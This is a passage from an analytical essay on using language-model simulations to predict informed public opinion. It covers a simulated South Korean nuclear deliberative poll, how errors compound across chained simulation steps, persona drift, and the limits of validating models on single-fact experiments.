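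Two routes can produce the same average support for a proposal while differing on every person's support. In a hypothetical example, average support before either route is 7 among Democrats and 3 among Republicans, and the parties are equally large.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| After talking to a chatbot | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

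The deliberative poll and the chatbot both raise average support by half a point. But if the poll shows what informed Democrats and Republicans would want, the chatbot's effect is wrong for both. Their agreement on the average is therefore some evidence of what an informed public would want, but much weaker evidence of what an informed member of either party would. Even the evidence about the average is weaker if the two methods share an error, as in Sturgis's comparison of deliberative polls with regressions. They could share one because chatbots learn from a great deal of text by the same kinds of experts who speak at deliberative polls.

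It isn't obvious which route is the better guide where they differ. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this. The deliberative polls may have narrowed the gap for reasons unrelated to information. After the weekend in Dallas, members of each party rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a feeling thermometer, and people may concede points to opponents they have come to like. Researchers could investigate this by telling a chatbot to present the strongest arguments from the other party. If the gap then shrank as much as it does in the polls, the arguments would be a likelier explanation for the polls' effect than meeting opponents in person.

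### A simulated nuclear poll

Language models can also simulate the participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares such a simulation with a real 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0 percent favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 percent after a three-day deliberative session.

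These stable figures leave out a large drop in the undecided share of the panel, from 35.8 percent at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. Deliberation helped many people form an opinion without much changing the balance between the two sides.

For each of six models, the researchers created 498 simulated participants, or agents, from the records of people who had answered the first survey. They chose records that matched the panel's mix of age, sex and initial opinion. Each agent's profile listed that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents first chose between resuming and halting, then read a short summary of each side's arguments and chose again. Next they debated in groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent read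 the discussion so far and spoke once.

The table gives the percentage of agents who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side. The last four columns show final answers under different conditions.

| | At the start | After information | After debate | Without hearing others | Told the real person's first answer | Fictional plant name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | | |
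| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 43.2 |

The six simulated panels started anywhere between 29 and 89 percent, and all of them ended the debate with a majority for halting construction. The real panel recommended the opposite, so a government that relied on any of the simulations would have expected the wrong recommendation.

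Most of the simulations also missed the change in support. In the real panel, support rose by 2.2 points from the first survey to the last. The simulated changes ranged from a fall of 46.0 points to a rise of 5.9, with an average error of 17 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 2.2 points. Support among DeepSeek's agents rose by 1.9 points, very close to the real change, but one good match among six models may be luck. Their support rose by 5 points after they read the summaries and then fell most of the way back during the debate, which did not happen in the real panel.

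The agents did better at ranking groups. Where two groups in the real survey, such as men and women or supporters of different parties, differed by more than 5 points at the start, the models usually identified which group supported resuming construction more. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna were right in all 21 such comparisons. But the six models' average errors in estimating a group's level of support ranged from 10 to 32 points.

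### Agents that never hear each other

To test whether the debate caused the changes, Jang and colleagues ran a version without one. Each agent spoke for three rounds as before but saw only its own earlier statements. The final results differed from those of the debate by at most 9 points, and by less than 3 points for four of the six models. In Tanzania, by contrast, the discussions and expert sessions changed opinion, while the video alone had little effect.

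Agents in both versions could see the two summaries throughout, so they may have kept reacting to them. But the same thing happened in debates on other policies where the agents had no summaries. Between 35 and 50 percent of agents changed sides over three rounds, and in five of six models the groups' average final position was nearly the same whether or not the agents could hear each other. Hearing each other had some effect on individual groups, mostly on a question about how to enforce environmental rules.

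Reading the transcripts would not reveal this problem. Two other language models rated the policy debates as respectful and well argued, but they scored the solitary agents' statements at least as high. A simulated discussion can therefore look like people persuading each other when most of the opinion change would have happened without the discussion.

The agents also responded strangely to the source of an argument. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving the argument's source. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93 percent switched sides when the label attributed the argument to their own previous turn, 75 percent when there was no label, 34 percent when the label named an expert, and 18 percent when it named another participant. In all six models, agents were less likely to accept an argument labeled as a fellow participant's than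 the same argument without a label.

In the policy debates, between 40 and 49 percent of agents changed sides when the prompt did not mention the position they had chosen at the start. Adding one line that restated this position before the first round reduced that share to between 0 and 15 percent.

In the nuclear simulation, the researchers used this line to tell agents what the real person had answered in the first survey. The final results moved closer to the real panel's, though five of the six models still fell short by 5 to 8 points and DeepSeek by 16. This improvement is weak evidence of better prediction, because the agents were mostly repeating an answer the researchers had supplied. Between 30 and 49 percent of the agents that received the line had just chosen the other side, and at least 88 percent of those ended on the side it stated.

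### Memory and other limits

The real poll's result was public, and all six models correctly recalled that the panel had recommended resuming construction. That memory should have pushed the agents towards resuming, so it can't easily explain why they ended up opposing it. To check whether it distorted the simulation in some other way, Jang and colleagues renamed the reactors Garam 1 and 2, removed the date and disguised the nearby places. With these changes, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0 to 18.7 percent. The new version kept details such as the construction costs and a recent earthquake, so a model might still have recognized the case.

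The simulation was much thinner than the real event. Each agent had only five attributes, which give little indication of what someone wants from energy policy and none of whether that person trusts engineers or fears earthquakes. Agents received two short summaries instead of the study materials, and made three rounds of brief statements instead of spending three days with experts, moderators and time for questions. Agents with richer profiles and more to read might behave differently. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped agents weigh the arguments.

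The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the simulation identified which people would change their minds. The comparison also covers only one real poll, on an issue where the balance of opinion barely moved. A model that exaggerates every change would look especially bad there, and might do better on a proposal like the American newborns' bond, where support fell sharply.

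Simulating a deliberation is only one way to predict its result. In Vivalt's study, models that forecast treatment effects directly, without simulating anyone, were fairly accurate about the size of the effects. Jang and colleagues could not fairly test direct forecasts of the Shin-Kori result because the models had already learned it. Their experiment is therefore evidence against using simulated discussion among agents to reach an informed opinion, but it leaves open whether the same models could directly forecast the outcome of a new deliberative poll.

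## How errors grow across simulated steps

The simulated citizens in Jang and colleagues' nuclear poll debated for three rounds, and each round started from what the model had written in the one before. Someone who wants to know what Marta would think of the bus lanes with full information could build a much longer chain of predictions. The model would predict her state after one fact, use that prediction as the starting point for her response to a second fact, and continue for twenty facts or a thousand. Even if each step is nearly right, the final answer can be badly wrong, because every step after the first starts from a slightly inaccurate picture of her.

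### A limit on the total error

Let M(x, i) be the state that the model predicts for a person in state x who learns fact i. After n facts, the real Marta's state is xₙ = F(xₙ₋₁, iₙ) and the simulated Marta's state is yₙ = M(yₙ₋₁, iₙ), with both starting from her actual state. Let dₙ be the distance between xₙ and yₙ, measured for simplicity in points of support on a scale from 0 to 100.

At each step the model makes a new error of at most e. It also starts from a state that is already wrong, and the step multiplies this existing error by at most L. So

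dₙ ≤ e + L × dₙ₋₁.

The error is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps it is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or Te when L = 1. The table gives this limit in points when e = 2.

| | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 19.9 |
| L = 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| L = 1.1 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 115 | 2,328 |

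When L = 0.9, the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), or 20 points, no matter how many steps are simulated. The upper limit on the error keeps growing if L is 1.1 instead, and it passes 100 points at the nineteenth step. From then on the limit is uninformative, because an error on a 100-point scale can't be larger than 100 points anyway.

These limits are worst cases, reached only if every new error is as large as possible, all the new errors point the same way, and every step magnifies the existing error as much as it can. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a more general version for models that predict probabilities. It also shows that the limit is tight for linear models without randomness, so no smaller limit holds for all such models.

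In the proof, L can describe either the model or the real system, whichever gives the smaller number. For Marta, the choice affects where the model has to be accurate. If L describes the model, e is the model's error in the states the real Marta passes through, which researchers could in principle measure by teaching people the same facts. If L describes Marta, e is the error in the states the simulated Marta passes through, and there may be no real people in those states. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that e holds in every state.

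### What L means for a person's views

Two hypothetical versions of Marta start with support for the bus lanes of 40 and 50. Both learn that the lanes would make her bus ten minutes faster. If their support then differs by 9 points, the ratio of the new gap to the old one is 0.9, and if it differs by 11 points, the ratio is 1.1. L is the largest such ratio among all pairs that could arise.

For a belief about a single quantity, L can be calculated from the learning rate α, the fraction of the way people move from their prior to the fact. Two people with different priors end up 1 − α times as far apart as they were, so L is 1 − α. L would be 0.38 in the experiment on US public debt, where α was 0.62 at first, and 0.92 among the students who learned what graduates earn, where α was 0.08.

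But learning a fact usually makes people's beliefs converge only on the subject it concerns. Suppose the model is wrong by 10 points about how much Marta minds traffic noise. Learning how many parking spaces the lanes remove will not correct that error, so all 10 points carry over to the next step. L is therefore at least 1 for her state as a whole, unless the facts bear on everything the model could have wrong.

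L can be far above 1 near a threshold. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told simulated people what share of their peers disagreed with them and asked whether they would keep their answer. Small shares had little effect, but opinions changed abruptly past a threshold, which was above 70 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. Two simulations that estimated disagreement at 65 and 75 percent could therefore continue with opposite opinions. Peer pressure isn't evidence, but people's responses to facts may have thresholds too. If Marta trusts the town's planners just enough to accept their figure, a model that slightly underestimates her trust will have her reject it.

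### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

How close a real chain comes to its worst case depends mostly on whether its errors go in the same direction. With L = 1 and ten steps, if each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total error has a standard deviation of 3 × √10, or about 9.5 points, because many of the errors cancel. If each step adds 3 points in the same direction, the total error is 30 points.

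A model that doubles every effect, as GPT-4 roughly did on average, falls between these cases. If ten facts each raise Marta's support by 2 points, the real increase is 20 points and the model predicts 40. If five facts each raise her support by 2 points and five each lower it by 2, the real and predicted changes are both zero. When effects add up, the model's error equals the size of the real net change. The error is therefore largest for the people whose support information would change most, and these are the people for whom idealization makes a difference.

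Better calibration helps a great deal. Vivalt's results suggest that the best recent models overstate effects by roughly 14 percent, so they would forecast a real change of 20 points as about 23. Small biases still matter in long chains, because bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random error grows only with the square root of that number. If each step has a bias of half a point and a random error of 3 points, the accumulated bias exceeds the typical accumulated random error after 36 steps.

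A bias that small is very hard to detect. Suppose researchers compare the model's forecasts with single-fact experiments that have 1,000 people per group, as in the bus-lane example. They would need about 320 such experiments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average bias of half a point. So a model could pass every single-fact test anyone is likely to run and still be 50 points off after a hundred steps.

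### Combinations and order

Each step of a chain must predict how a fact affects someone who already knows the earlier facts, but single-fact experiments measure its effect on people who mostly don't know them. Suppose learning that the lanes make buses faster raises Marta's support by 6 points, and learning that the bus company will drop her route next year lowers it by 3. Adding these effects gives an increase of 3 points. But faster buses are no use to her if her route is gone, so after learning both facts she might end up 5 points below where she started. The 8-point difference between the sum and the actual result is the interaction between the two facts.

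Ten facts can be paired in 45 ways and ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and experiments that test one fact at a time don't test any of these pairs or orders. Researchers could feasibly test the pairs by tossing a coin for each participant and each fact to decide whether to show it, so that about a quarter of participants would see any given pair. If support has a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 4,900 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point interaction in a particular pair. With a correction for testing 45 pairs at once, they would need about 10,500.

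When people learn several facts, the effects may not simply add up. They showed no sign of adding up among Cox's students who read all five texts on the death penalty.

Language models may predict some interactions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites Cui and colleagues' (2025) large replication of psychology and management experiments. The models in that study reproduced interactions as well as the effects of single factors, but the effects were consistently larger in the models than in people. The interactions were between features of invented scenarios, so they give only indirect evidence about what happens when someone learns two facts.

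The order of information matters whenever recent information counts for more. Suppose Marta's support starts at 50 and each fact she hears moves it halfway towards a set level, which is 80 for one fact and 20 for the other. If she hears the favourable fact first, her support goes to 65 and then to 42.5. In the reverse order, it goes to 35 and then to 57.5, ending above the midpoint instead of below it.

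Railton's suggestion that small steps might add up to A+ depends on their order making no difference. If order does matter, "what Marta would want if she knew both facts" has no single answer, even for someone who can predict every step perfectly. Averaging over many orders would produce a number, but it wouldn't describe any particular version of Marta. Clear reasoning might remove the problem, since someone who weighs all the evidence together has no reason to favour whatever they learned last. That would require the kind of change called G earlier, which experiments with single facts don't produce.

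### States that no experiment has covered

Engineers met a similar problem in imitation learning, which trains programs to copy human behaviour. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell tested their methods on a kart-racing game, with a human driver as the expert. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so a program that learns only from such driving has few examples of what to do at the edge. A small steering error moves it towards the edge, where it steers worse, and it soon reaches places the expert never went. Because the program's own actions determine its later inputs, its accuracy on the expert's inputs is weak evidence of how well it will perform alone.

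In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that a program that can't get back on track after its first mistake may be wrong at every later step. If a program has a 1 percent chance of error at each step while it is on track, and is wrong at every step after its first mistake, it would make about 2 mistakes on average over 20 steps, compared with 0.2 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Over 100 steps, it would make about 37 instead of 1.

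A simulated Marta can also become unlike most survey respondents as the steps accumulate. After ten steps, she may remember ten figures exactly and have revised her opinion after most of them. A model's success with ordinary respondents is therefore weak evidence about how well it predicts her eleventh response.

As a remedy, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes letting the program act, recording the situations it gets into, asking the expert what to do in each one, and training the program again on all the answers. If the expert can recover from the program's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The recovery condition is essential, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case,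 a program that can question the expert does no better than one that only watches.

Researchers could do the equivalent for opinions by teaching real people the same facts after every five simulated steps, measuring their views, and restarting the chain from those views. With e = 2 and L = 1.1, this would limit the error to about 12.2 points, apart from measurement noise. Without restarts, the limit would reach 115 points at step twenty.

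But although an expert driver can take the wheel at the edge of the track, nobody can put the real Marta into a state that a simulation invented. Researchers can only look for people who resemble the simulated Marta, or teach people until they do. Once they have taught people all twenty facts, they can measure the answer directly and no longer need the chain. The remedy is therefore limited to what real people can learn, and full-information theories concern a person who knows much more than that.

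### A test with 391 people

Pohl and colleagues tested how much a simulation depends on its starting point. They recruited 391 people in the UK through Prolific and asked for their views, on a scale from −2 to 2, on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, then answered again, which gave 1,173 pairs of answers. Six language models simulated every participant, using the person's demographic characteristics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real first answer.

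| Model | Average of human minus simulated answer | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only Llama's answers were significantly biased in one direction after the researchers corrected for testing six models. In the table, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest bias but the second-largest average absolute error. Its errors would largely cancel in a forecast of public opinion, but not in a forecast for one person.

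The researchers then withheld the real first answers, so the models had to predict each person's starting position from the other information and update that instead. All six models predicted too few people at the extremes, and each model's predictions of the updated views then differed significantly from the real ones. Proma and colleagues' 12 models also failed to reproduce people's initial beliefs.

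The success with real starting positions is modest, because opinions across the three topics together changed little. A forecast that repeated each person's first answer would also have shown little overall bias. All six models got the distribution of updated views wrong. Their simulated people changed their minds more often than the real participants did, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models produced too many neutral answers. The models' rankings of which comments a participant would find convincing were unrelated to the participant's own. Some errors also cancelled across topics. When the statement opposed basic income, people's support for it fell by 0.36 after they read the comments, but the support of Gemini's simulated people fell by only 0.05. A chain that stays on one topic and keeps the same wording could repeat an error like that at every step.

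In a chained simulation, only the first step starts from people's real positions. The second starts from the model's output, which already contains too many neutral people. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting danger "simulation drift". They compared only a single step with human responses, so they did not measure how fast drift happens. A prediction one step from a real answer is a much better starting point than one based on age and personality, so their test from scratch is more informative about step twenty than about step two, where it probably exaggerates the error.

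### Drift in long simulations

The clearest measurements come from simulations in which the agents receive no new information. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents different opinions about subsidies for electric vehicles, on a scale from −1 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.47. In one version, the agents only answered the same survey for 20 rounds. They could see their own earlier answers but had no discussion. By the end, the standard deviation had risen to 0.60 for gpt-4.1, leaving the group polarized, and fallen to 0.14 for claude-opus-5, leaving it close to consensus. The researchers had no human comparison group, but the agents learned nothing that could justify either change.

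Agents with firmly worded positions drifted less. In all five models tested this way, every agent stayed on its own side for 20 rounds when it heard nobody else. When the agents discussed the subsidies with each other, 40 percent of the claude-opus-5 agents had changed sides by the end, while the gpt-4.1 agents remained in two separate camps. A researcher can reduce drift by writing stronger commitments into the profiles, but the strength of those commitments also affects how much the agents respond to arguments, which the simulation was supposed to predict.

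Checking whether each simulated person stays the same can also miss errors in the group as a whole. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared the values that simulated people expressed in their first two conversations with those they expressed over all their conversations. By the stricter of two measures, even the least stable model changed only 6.4 percent of them. Yet the simulated population had far fewer people with moderate values than the World Values Survey, whose distribution it was meant to match.

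Researchers have proposed several causes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found models straying from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because a growing transcript outweighs the original description of the person. *SPASM* (2026) suggests that a model playing a client tends to "snap back" into the helpful assistant it was trained to be, offering support and advice. This would fit the results of *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025), which paired simulated people for conversations. Telling both opponents to hold a firm stance raised their agreement by 0.20 on a five-point scale, when it should have lowered it.

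Training can reduce drift when records of real events are available. In *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinion developed on social media during real events. They trained part of their system on chains of its own predictions, penalizing departures from what had happened several steps later. They also tracked each participant's opinion instead of only a summary of the public mood. Over long runs, their system scored 0.31 on a standard measure of the mismatch between simulated and real opinion, compared with 1.25 for an earlier system.

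Zhang and colleagues also explain how a simulation without such records of individual opinion can lock in a majority. Suppose 60 percent of simulated people favour a policy and the next group reads a summary of that result. If the summary is accurate enough and the group leans even slightly further towards the majority than the summary indicates, the error is systematic and the majority tends to grow at every step until outside news arrives. Their training method can correct this error for social media because the real course of opinion is on record. To use the method on Marta's chain, researchers would need records of people who learned one fact after another over many steps.

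### When early errors fade

A long chain could still work if evidence brings people with different starting views closer together. Two residents who begin 40 points apart may end up close after reading the same twenty facts, since both are learning about the same town. With L = 0.9, an error of 10 points at the first step would shrink to about 1.4 points by the twentieth. The model could therefore work from an imperfect description of Marta, because the facts would make up for many of its early mistakes.

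The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in deliberative polls, which offers some support for this. But it did not narrow after conversations with chatbots, so information alone may not have this effect. Average positions can also converge while many individuals move apart.

Early errors can fade simply because the simulation gives little weight to anything but the latest facts. In the example where each fact moves Marta halfway, L is 0.5, so the starting point and any early errors soon have little effect, but so do the early facts. After ten facts, the last one has a weight of 1/2 and the first has a weight of 1/1,024.

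Now suppose that Marta instead gives her starting view and each fact equal weight:

support after n facts = (x₀ + f₁ + … + fₙ)/(n + 1),

where fₖ is the level of support that fact k favours. After 19 facts, a 20-point error in her starting view has shrunk to 1 point, every fact still counts equally, and their order makes no difference. An optimist needs errors to fade in this second way. Shuffling the facts and running the simulation again would help to tell the two apart.

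The model can also add new errors at each step. If L = 0.9 and it adds 2 points in the same direction every time, the simulated Marta settles 20 points away from the real one. Simulations that started from very different opinions would all arrive at the same wrong answer.

Errors can also grow across simulated steps even when they fade in the real system. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems, such as robots, in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. They proved that a program copying an expert can still make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, if its responses are smooth and it learns only from examples of the expert. The program may be accurate on the expert's path but inaccurate elsewhere, and its own responses can make a stable system unstable. In one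 simulation, doing nothing led to larger errors than the trained programs made at first, but eventually to smaller errors than any of them made. The forecast of "no change" could likewise become more accurate than a long chain of plausible predictions about Marta.

The theorem does not apply directly to language models, which choose among separate words. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors compound much more slowly when the choices are separate. They also prove that simple copying works well if the training examples are spread widely enough. For opinions, this would mean testing each fact on people with a wide range of starting views and levels of knowledge, including combinations that are rare in an ordinary sample.

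### Agreement that comes from the model

When simulations from different starting points reach the same opinion, the cause may be the model's own biases rather than the evidence.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) produced this effect deliberately in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, presented it as the age of another man, and asked again. The answers soon depended very little on the first age and reflected what GPT-4 assumed about lifespans in general. Across nine tasks of this kind, the chains of answers settled within 1 to 11 steps.

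In theory, this happens because each answer combines the information in the question with the model's prior assumptions. The next question contains only a small random sample based on that answer, so the starting information is gradually lost while the assumptions enter again at every step. In one set of chains, the model estimated how often a coin lands heads, starting from 30, 50 or 70 percent. Most chains ended near 0 or 100 percent, without any evidence that the coin was so biased. Chains of human participants show a similar pattern, so the mechanism isn't unique to language models.

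The mathematical argument assumes that the model draws each answer at random in proportion to its probability. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes this random sampling from deterministic answering, for which the argument may fail. Marta's chain also differs from the chains in the argument because it adds true facts and can carry her whole profile forward. It should resemble them more closely when the model ignores more of the profile or when the facts are more evenly balanced.

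Balanced arguments may pull simulated people towards the model's own opinion, which is a particular worry because deliberative polls and fair information experiments aim for balance. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) ran 4,400 simulations with four models and 55 policy statements. It also measured each model's own answer, given when the model wasn't playing anyone. When one agent argued for a statement, the others generally moved away from the model's own answer and towards the persuader. When two agents argued for opposite sides, average opinion after ten rounds was much closer to the model's own answer. So if a simulated Marta reads equally strong cases for and against the bus lanes, her final opinion may mostly be the model's opinion of bus lanes.

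Researchers can look for this by changing what the simulated person cares about. In the earlier inheritance tax example, Marta gave family homes a weight of 3 and schools a weight of 1. Paul has the opposite weights. If the full evidence implies that the tax does moderate harm to family homes (b = −0.5) and clearly helps schools (b = +1), Marta's informed support would be 3 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = −0.5, and Paul's would be 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 1 = 2.5. Learning the facts should bring their beliefs about the tax's effects together, but Marta should still oppose the tax and Paul should still support it. If a long simulation makes them equally supportive, it has failed to preserve the difference in their weights.

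## Whether success on single facts validates longer extrapolation

Suppose a language model has correctly forecast experiments on taxes, immigration and a dozen other subjects. Marta's town council now asks it what residents would think of the bus lanes if they knew everything relevant. Nobody can check the answer directly, but the council might argue for trusting it like this:

1. The model correctly predicts how single facts change preferences in new experiments.
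2. A longer idealization consists of steps of the same kind.
3. The steps combine in the way the model assumes.
4. Therefore, the model's predictions about longer idealizations deserve trust.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this kind of reasoning "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model matches people in one setting, then use it in another where they have no human data. Some draw very broad conclusions this way. Binz and colleagues (2025), for example, say their model can simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Hullman and colleagues think the approach is useful for exploring ideas and choosing what to test, but that it can't replace a test, because a good match in one setting doesn't rule out systematic errors in another.

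### Right answers for different reasons

There is good evidence that models can predict new experiments. GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished studies as well as those of published ones, and the newer models in Vivalt's comparison clearly beat a forecast of "no change".

But a model can pass some tests without responding to the facts. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from the archive of 70 survey experiments. A prediction passed if the data showed with reasonable confidence that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons. Predicting zero effect for every comparison passed on 72, including 42 of those 58. Those 42 passes show little except that the human effects were small.

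The other 16 passes are better evidence. A simulation that ignored the treatments but was as noisy as GPT-4 would pass fewer than two comparisons that "no change" failed. Shao and colleagues also rescaled GPT-4's predictions using the other studies in the archive, which reduced the squared error from 10 percent below that of "no change" to 66 percent below it. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the treatments, though much too strongly.

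A harder problem is that a model can be right about a preference but wrong about the beliefs behind it. Andre and colleagues (2026) told some of 4,003 Americans that 79 percent of the population think people in the US should try to fight global warming. Participants' beliefs about what other Americans think and do rose by 0.351 standard deviations, but their willingness to speak up about the climate hardly changed (0.007). Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the same people from their earlier answers. It predicted a change of 0.028 in willingness to speak up, which is close enough to count as correct. But the simulated people's beliefs rose by only 0.065, less than a fifth of the real change. The simulation did correctly predict that the people who had most underestimated support would change their beliefs most.

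In the notation used earlier, the model got P(F(x, i)) about right but F(x, i) wrong. The error doesn't affect a one-step forecast. But suppose the next fact is about a campaign that will succeed only if most people join it. Many of the real participants now think most people would join, while the simulated ones have barely changed their minds. So despite a nearly perfect first forecast, the model could be badly wrong about how participants respond to the second fact.

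### How much one success is worth

Correctly predicting how people respond to a single fact may add little support for a model's longer extrapolations. A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate this by comparing two hypotheses about the model. The first is that it tracks how people respond to reasons, including what they believe, what they care about, and how a fact connects the two. The second is that it has learned patterns in survey results, for example that most facts change opinions very little and that people support a tax more when they learn that few families pay it.

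Suppose the model would pass a test on single facts with probability 0.9 if it tracks reasons and 0.8 if it has only learned patterns. Someone who starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely should, after a pass, give the first a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The success raises the probability only from 50 to 53 percent, because the two hypotheses predict nearly the same result.

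Suppose the model also takes a test on bundles of facts that people have rarely seen together. A model that tracks reasons would pass with probability 0.7, but one that has learned patterns would pass with probability only 0.2, because there are few survey results to copy. If the model passes this test too, the odds that it tracks reasons are (0.9 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.9 to 1, a probability of about 80 percent.

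It would take 12 successes on single facts to reach the same figure if each one were independent evidence, but they probably wouldn't be. A model that can predict how opinions about taxes usually change will pass several tests on taxes for the same reason, so the fifth success adds less evidence than the first.

The 80 percent is the probability that the model tracks reasons, and a model that tracks reasons could still be wrong about what Marta would prefer with full information. If its long-range predictions are right half the time when it tracks reasons and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, the probability that such a prediction is right is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 41 percent.

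The result depends on the two likelihoods, and a pattern-learner might do much worse than 0.8 on single facts if the test is demanding enough. With the pass mark that Shao and colleagues examined, the likelihoods may be even closer together than 0.8 and 0.9, since a forecast of zero passed more often than GPT-4 did. A test would separate the hypotheses better if it included surprising facts, such as the one about the estate tax, and counted only predictions that beat "no change".

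### New people, new facts and new kinds of step

Longer idealizations arguably consist of the same kind of step as learning a single fact. People who know a lot about a town's transport learned it piece by piece, and learning the twentieth fact was no different in kind from learning the first. Railton relied on a similar thought when he suggested that limited changes might add up to A+.

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) distinguishes between repeating an experiment with new participants, which shows whether a pattern recurs, and changing its rules or incentives, which shows whether the pattern persists under different conditions. Most successes in predicting the first kind of result would not show whether the model can predict the second.

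In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured how well predictions hold for new groups of people. Participants in many separate groups had said what guaranteed sum of money they considered as good as a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The researchers fitted two economic theories of risk and two flexible machine-learning methods to some groups and tested them on others. They divided each method's error in the new group by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to that group.

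Within a single group, the machine-learning methods usually predicted slightly better than the economic theories, but the machine-learning methods were less reliable in new groups. For prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, the middle 90 percent of the error ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62. For a random forest, a machine-learning method, the range was 1.02 to 6.42. When all the groups had faced the same gambles, the methods did about equally well, so the random forest seems to have had trouble with new gambles rather than new people.

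A model that has passed tests on new people may likewise fail on new facts. The comparison isn't exact, since a random forest learns only from the dataset it is given, while a language model is trained on text about a very wide range of subjects. Vivalt's models also did well on trials quite unlike most survey experiments. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review that covers the gambling result, says researchers need more evidence on how widely that result applies.

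The main version of Andrews and colleagues' method assumes that old and new settings are random draws from the same population of settings. That might be roughly true when the new setting involves one new fact about local transport, but not when it involves a resident who has already learned a thousand facts, because the earlier experiments included no such resident. Another version allows the settings to come from different populations, but it requires a limit on how much the populations differ, and nobody knows what limit would cover a fully informed Marta.

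### From 2018 back to 1990

Economists have already made this kind of inference about inflation. *LLM Survey Framework* (Wu, Xi and Xie, 2025) started from a large experiment by Weber and colleagues that ran in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. The experiment told Americans either the recent inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, or the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast. People relied on the information a great deal when inflation was low and hardly at all once it was high, probably because they were already following prices by then.

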